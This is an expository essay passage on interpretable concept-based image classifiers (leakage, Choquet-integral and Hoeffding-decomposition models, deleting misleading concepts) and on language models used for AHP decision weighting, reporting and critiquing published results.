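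A graded concept score can carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose a jointly trained model has to tell trucks from cars, and one of its concepts is "wheels". Every vehicle in the data has wheels, so the true answer can't separate the classes. But the network might learn to output 0.9 for trucks and 0.7 for cars (invented numbers), because any difference between the classes helps it classify them. A cut-off of 0.5 would then recognise wheels perfectly, while a cut-off of 0.8 on the same score would separate trucks from cars perfectly. The explanation "truck, because of the wheels" is false, and a user who corrects a car's score from 0.7 to 1 changes the model's prediction to "truck". Monotonicity doesn't prevent this, because the truck score does rise with the wheels score.

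This fault is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines its main form as

I(concept score; class) > I(true concept; class)

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With equal numbers of cars and trucks, the left side is 1 bit in the example and the right side is 0. In interconcept leakage, the scores of two concepts reveal more about each other than the true concepts do. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turned both forms into numerical measures.

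*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied these measures to four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a concept-task leakage of 0.052, and the highest leakage among the designs was 0.108. ECBM had the lowest, 0.002, but this was because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. Low leakage is therefore useful only if the concepts determine the prediction.

Debole and colleagues list other faults, with examples from photographs of celebrities. A model can get "necktie" wrong and still use it to distinguish men from women. A score for "bangs" can change with hair colour. They tested three designs that learn concepts from a vision-language model such as CLIP, and found that the concept labels from such models can differ considerably from experts' labels. The designs often predicted the right class from poor concepts, so class accuracy is a poor guide to whether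 the concepts are sound. They are less sure that all leakage is bad, since in some settings it made models respond better to users' corrections.

CLIP can also give similar scores to concepts that a picture shows and concepts it only suggests, according to tests that Kazmierczak and colleagues cite. Their list of bird concepts for one experiment includes "melodious song", which CLIP scores even though a photograph cannot show a song.

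### Eight nodes between concepts and classes

CLIP mixes up related concepts, and CHOQOLATE, the method of Kazmierczak and colleagues, is meant to make the mixture readable rather than remove it. It has two layers of 2-additive Choquet integrals. Each of the eight nodes in the first layer combines all the concept scores, and the second layer computes one score per class from the eight nodes. Training changes only the Choquet weights.

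The program rescales each concept separately, so its lowest score in the training pictures becomes 0 and its highest 1. This avoids a problem in CB2, where a rise in "wheels" lowered "trailer". But as with pixels, rescaling doesn't make the scales commensurate.

For pictures of cats, dogs and cars with 39 concepts, each node has 39² = 1,521 weights. These are too many to read, so the user sees a word cloud for each node, in which a concept's size shows its Shapley value. No one specified which concepts belong together, but one node groups "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", and another groups "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine".

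To explain this grouping, Kazmierczak and colleagues derive the slope that training follows in a single Choquet layer. As in CB2's concept scores, a softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Let θᵢ be the unrestricted number behind weight wᵢ. Then

slope for θᵢ = (p − y) × wᵢ × (φᵢ − C)

Here p is the model's probability for a class, and y is 1 if that class is correct and 0 if it isn't. Term i can be a concept score or the minimum or maximum of two concept scores, and φᵢ is its value for the picture. C is the value of the whole integral. Training moves θᵢ in the direction opposite to the slope.

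In an invented example, the model gives a photograph of a car a 60% probability of "car", so p − y = −0.4. With only three terms, C is 0.79.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Slope | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.026 | Gains weight |
| Headlight | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.001 | Hardly changes |
| Beak | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.028 | Loses weight |

Terms above the integral's value gain weight and terms below it lose weight. The slope is proportional to the weight, so a concept's weight barely changes once it is close to zero. If the weight of "beak" fell to 0.001, its slope would be about 1% of what it was. Related concepts keep some weight because their scores are high in the same pictures.

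The training records fit this account. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, "train" quickly gained most of the weight in one node and "frisbee" in another. Concepts related to these two then gained weight, while the weights of unrelated ones fell to zero. The records matter because the proof covers only a single layer whose outputs are class scores, and these nodes are one layer further down.

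However, the proof does not depend on some terms being minimums or maximums, so it would also hold for an ordinary weighted average with softmax weights. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this on COCO by removing parts of the model. They used a Gini index to measure how strongly each node concentrates on a few concepts. The index is 0 if all concepts count equally and close to 1 if one dominates. Softmax weights without pair terms gave an index of 0.69, and adding the pair terms barely changed the index or the accuracy. Pair terms without softmax weights gave only 0.43. Adding a penalty on the pair terms raised the index to 0.77. Most of the organisation therefore comes from a property that the weighted sum in the earliest MCDA models already had.

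The vanishing slopes may also prevent a useful concept from ever improving after a poor random start, so a different start could produce different groups.

### Accuracy and node quality

The four other methods in the comparison also had to use eight nodes. The table gives CHOQOLATE's result and, in brackets, the best result among the others. Coherence is the average correlation between the scores of the concepts a node relies on.

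| Pictures | Classes | Concepts | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs and cars | 3 | 39 | 95.1 (96.7) | 0.92 (0.40) | 0.68 (0.61) |
| Architectural styles | 4 | 15 | 68.9 (58.1) | 0.70 (0.39) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Types of place (COCO) | 6 | 80 | 64.2 (56.9) | 0.78 (0.43) | 0.41 (0.41) |
| Bird species | 200 | 226 | 34.2 (35.8) | 0.98 (0.48) | 0.49 (0.39) |

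CHOQOLATE's nodes are much more concentrated than the others, and its accuracy is similar or better. Its advantage in coherence is smaller and disappears on two of the four data sets.

Accuracy on birds is only 34% because eight nodes have to separate 200 species. In a further test, accuracy fell from 88% with 20 species to 76% with 50, 68% with 100 and 55% with all 200. The paper says this test also used the standard configuration, so the 55% conflicts with the 34%. The test's coherence for the 200 species is 0.32, which would put CHOQOLATE behind its best competitor. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the bird results can't support a precise comparison.

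The temperature setting controls much of the trade-off between accuracy and readability. All class scores lie between 0 and 1, so the program divides them by this small number before turning them into probabilities. At the standard temperature of 0.005, a class that scores 0.02 higher than its only alternative gets a probability of 98%. On COCO without the penalty, raising the temperature to 0.05 made explanations much shorter, with the Gini index rising from 0.69 to 0.97, but cut accuracy from 65% to 52%.

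### Removing a misleading concept

Because the weights are positive and belong to named concepts, a user can delete a concept after training. The program sets every first-layer weight involving it to zero and rescales the rest. Take an invented node:

0.4 × webbed feet + 0.2 × lake + 0.3 × min(webbed feet, lake) + 0.1 × long neck

Deleting "lake" removes the second and third terms. The remaining weights, 0.4 and 0.1, become 0.8 and 0.2. Kazmierczak and colleagues say that relative contributions within a node stay the same. This is true of the remaining weights, but the Shapley value of "webbed feet" falls from 5.5 times that of "long neck" to 4 times.

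They tested deletion on two data sets with known misleading clues. In Waterbirds, researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds so that the type of bird matched the background in 95% of training pictures but not in the test pictures. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. The test measures accuracy for the worst group, such as water birds on land, because a model that relies on the background is most likely to fail on those pictures. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

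| Method | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CHOQOLATE, all concepts | 46.5 ± 2.9 | 23.9 ± 2.7 |
| Misleading concepts left out before training | 60.3 ± 3.5 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Misleading concepts deleted after training | 68.3 ± 10.1 | 37.8 ± 12.0 |
| Group-DRO | 67.3 ± 9.5 | 47.2 ± 3.2 |

Group-DRO trains a model with extra weight on the groups it handles worst, but someone must first label the groups. Deletion needs neither group labels nor retraining, and its overall accuracy was higher than Group-DRO's on both data sets. These advantages make it attractive for a model already in use, but its results vary so much between runs that a user can't count on getting the average improvement.

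On CelebA, every method in the comparison was less than 50% accurate in the worst group, which is worse than a coin toss. Deletion also depends on knowing which concepts mislead. The researchers took them from the definition of the data set, but an organisation would have to find them. Even then, if CLIP's score for "webbed feet" rises when there is water in the picture, deleting "lake" doesn't remove all the information about the water.

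### What merging can hide

Kazmierczak and colleagues argue that a word cloud shows CLIP's confusion, which a single name would hide. They have a point, because if CLIP can't distinguish a tail from a muzzle, "ear, muzzle, torso" describes the evidence more accurately than "tail".

But the word cloud doesn't show whether concepts belong together in the world or only in CLIP. The coherence measure has the same weakness because it uses correlations between CLIP's scores. A node that merged "webbed feet" with "lake" could score well on coherence, although relying on that combination is the fault the Waterbirds test is designed to detect. An expert would also struggle to approve a node's weight, since "ear, muzzle, torso" isn't a criterion she had before the program formed it.

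Positive weights also prevent the explanation of a "car" prediction from including the absence of ears, even when the lack of animal features is why "car" scores highest. Entering each concept a second time as 1 minus its score would allow such explanations, but it would double the inputs and quadruple the weights in each node. Even without this doubling, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of concepts. With the 4,751 concepts that another study used for ImageNet, eight nodes would need about 181 million weights.

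### One curve for each concept

That study is *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026). Co-author Labreuche also worked on CB2, but this model has no Choquet integrals. It scores each class by summing one curve per concept, much like the additive value model. Unlike a Choquet weight, a curve can slope downward, so the concept "beak" can lower the score for the class "dog".

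The procedure first fits gradient-boosted trees to the concept scores, separately for each class. An algorithm called TreeHFD then splits the trees' output into curves. The procedure keeps the curves that vary most, up to a chosen average number per class, such as five. If at least 80% of a curve's movement is in one direction, the whole curve is constrained to move in that direction. The procedure then fits the trees again under these constraints. As in the NEUR-HCI tests, the directions come from the data instead of from a decision maker.

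The name refers to the Hoeffding decomposition, which writes a function as a sum of effects of single inputs, pairs and larger groups. Each effect must average to zero when only some of its inputs are fixed, so the effect of a pair can't contain anything that single-input curves could express. If every combination of scores is possible, only one set of curves satisfies these conditions, and concepts that add no information about the class get a flat curve at zero.

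Bénard and colleagues show with a small simulation why a weighted sum lacks this property. Let g₁ be the score of a relevant concept. The class score is 0 while g₁ is below 0.5 and then rises as 10(g₁ − 0.5). An irrelevant concept has a score g₂ that falls from 1 to 0 as g₁ goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 0 afterwards. Apart from noise, the class score then equals

10g₁ + 5g₂ − 5

A weighted sum can approximate the bend at 0.5 only by using g₂, so it gives this irrelevant concept a substantial weight. The weighted sum explained 80% of the variance with g₁ alone and 94% with both concepts. The curves explained 99%, with a contribution from g₂ close to zero.

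For a larger test, they gave every real concept an irrelevant twin, made from its score by cutting off the highest values and adding noise. The table compares a sparse weighted sum with the curves, at an average of five concepts per class. The last two columns show the share of each model's selected concepts that were twins.

| Pictures | Classes | Accuracy, weighted sum (%) | Accuracy, curves (%) | Twins, weighted sum (%) | Twins, curves (%) |
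|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 57.5 | 67.7 | 78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 35 | 0.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 50 | 0 |
| RESISC (satellite images) | 45 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 42 | 3.5 |
| Bird species | 200 | 44.1 | 40.4 | 72 | 24 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 41.2 | 60.5 | 72 | 3.8 |

Twins made up half of each list, so a program picking at random would select about 50%. The weighted sum did worse than that on three data sets. The curves did worst on birds, which had only about 30 pictures per species. With ten concepts per class, the accuracies moved closer together. On birds, the curves reached 62.6% and the weighted sum 64.5%. Both are far above CHOQOLATE's 34%, though the models used different concept lists and only CHOQOLATE had to pass everything through eight nodes.

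Deleting odd concepts also showed that the weighted sum relied on them more than the curves did. In their CIFAR-10 models with ten concepts per class, the researchers judged 13 concepts clearly irrelevant in the weighted sum, such as "horse's foot" for "frog", and five in the curves. Deleting these cut the weighted sum's accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, but the curves' only from 96.2% to 95.1%. A stricter reader would find more than five in the curves, since their "truck" score alone rises with "gymnastic apparatus", "wishbone" and "pennon".

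In another test, the training pictures of beds mostly contained cats, and the test pictures contained dogs. After the researchers deleted "cat", the share of beds recognised fell from 78% to zero for the weighted sum and from 87% to 82% for the curves. Over six such tests, average accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points for the weighted sum and 1.7 for the curves, although in one test both fell by almost the same amount.

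Bénard and colleagues explain a single prediction by looking for a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the class. This follows the logical notion of relevance that critics of Shapley values prefer. For one satellite image of a highway, the set contained four concepts, including "on-ramps and off-ramps" and "markings and lanes for traffic". The "highway" score also used three other concepts, but no change to them could have altered the result.

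None of this corrects errors in CLIP's scores. In the satellite model, the "forest" score rises with "recreational activities (swimming, boating)", perhaps because forests and water have similar colours from above. Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's score can still contain information about the class that is unrelated to the concept's name. Their theorem shows which scores add information, but it doesn't test whether that information matches the name.

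### Language models that supply criteria and weights

A language model can replace the deep network when the inputs are documents, and can suggest criteria, compare them and score the options. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) uses language models for the whole of AHP.

The researchers tested the idea on legal questions. One question was whether "Salt", as a trademark for packages of sodium chloride, is generic, descriptive, suggestive, arbitrary or fanciful. The possible answers are the options, and the model must produce criteria for judging them, such as the link between the mark and the product. Pairs of law students trained by an MCDA specialist first did the same exercise by hand. The researchers discarded 12 of the students' 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent,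 which left 60 questions.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In plain prompting, the language model answers without AHP. The other versions put the AHP instructions into one prompt, spread them over three steps, or divide them among "agents", which are separate calls to the language model with different roles.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
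| Plain prompting | 68.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| AHP in one prompt | 66.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| AHP in three steps | 43.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Agents with fixed roles | 36.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Agents with automatic roles | – | – | 65.0 | 81.7 |

AHP lowered accuracy in 12 of the 14 comparisons. Both improvements came from GPT-4o-mini, and the larger one was five more correct answers out of 60. Han and colleagues conclude that the method suits stronger models, but one model's gain on 60 questions is weak evidence for this. The conclusion is still plausible, and newer models may well do better than these four, which date from 2023 and 2024.

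It is also unclear how much the answers depend on the intermediate steps. Another language model judged which version's criteria came closest to the students'. For GPT-4o-mini, it chose the three-step version for 40 of 75 questions and the single prompt for 13, yet the single prompt gave more correct answers. Several sets of criteria may lead to the right answer, or the model may find the answer in some other way and make little use of the criteria.

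Legal classification is also an odd test of AHP because its questions have right answers, as did the questions about the areas of the geometric figures. The researchers' second test, ranking ten universities, is closer to a matter of preference, but it measures agreement with weights that a publisher chose. AHP improved the agreement in two cases and reduced it in two others.

### Whose preferences the weights express

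Suppose the buyer asks a language model to weight her three criteria, and it gives 0.5 for position accuracy, 0.3 for heading accuracy and 0.2 for completeness (invented numbers). System A then scores 0.73, B 0.60 and C 0.48. With her own weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, A and B tied. The new calculation is as easy to follow as the old one, but its weights don't come from the preferences of anyone at the airport. They come from the texts the model learned from, its developer's later training and the wording of the question. Saaty's consistency ratio can't detect this, since a model can give perfectly consistent comparisons that are unrelated to the buyer's preferences.

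The objection is weaker when the model suggests criteria or assigns scores. The decision maker can easily accept or reject a suggested criterion, and it may remind her of something she had forgotten. A score for completeness is a factual claim that an engineer can check against a test report. But weights reflect what the decision maker is willing to give up, so she has to supply them or at least confirm them through comparisons of her own. She should make those comparisons before seeing the model's, or she may adopt its weights out of convenience.

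If answering the questions helps a decision maker form her preferences, as Roy's school believes, a program that answers for her also takes away her chance to think about what the weights commit her to. Han and colleagues want to assist legal experts rather than replace them.

### An auditable last step

In all these systems, a readable formula comes after a network that nobody can read. The formula still shows a user where to start looking, which a black box alone would not. If she sees that "tail" has raised a cat's score, she can check the photograph for a tail. She can also delete a concept and measure the effect, as in the bed pictures.

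The language-model version of AHP can lose even this. The published prompt for the last fixed-role agent contains the weights and an instruction to identify the best answer and explain the choice. It doesn't require scores or a sum, so the answer need not follow from the weights. The paper's formula for computing the weights is also wrong under its own definition of the comparisons. If position is 4 times as important as completeness, the formula gives position a weight of 0.2 and completeness a weight of 0.8. Ordinary software should do the arithmetic from comparisons the language model has written down, so that an auditor could at least repeat the calculation.

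Repeating the calculation would not show that the inputs were right. The lung allocation score has the same problem with its antibody figures, but somebody can ask the hospital how it measured them. A CLIP score has no comparable measurement procedure to ask about. Small error rates also add up. If each of five concept scores is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right in only 59% of explanations.

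People can therefore understand the whole system only as well as they know what the scores measure, which they can learn only by testing. They can compare the scores with human labels on a sample of pictures from the place where the system will be used. They can also edit the pictures. If the "tail" score stays high after someone paints out the cat's tail, the formula should not use that score under that name.
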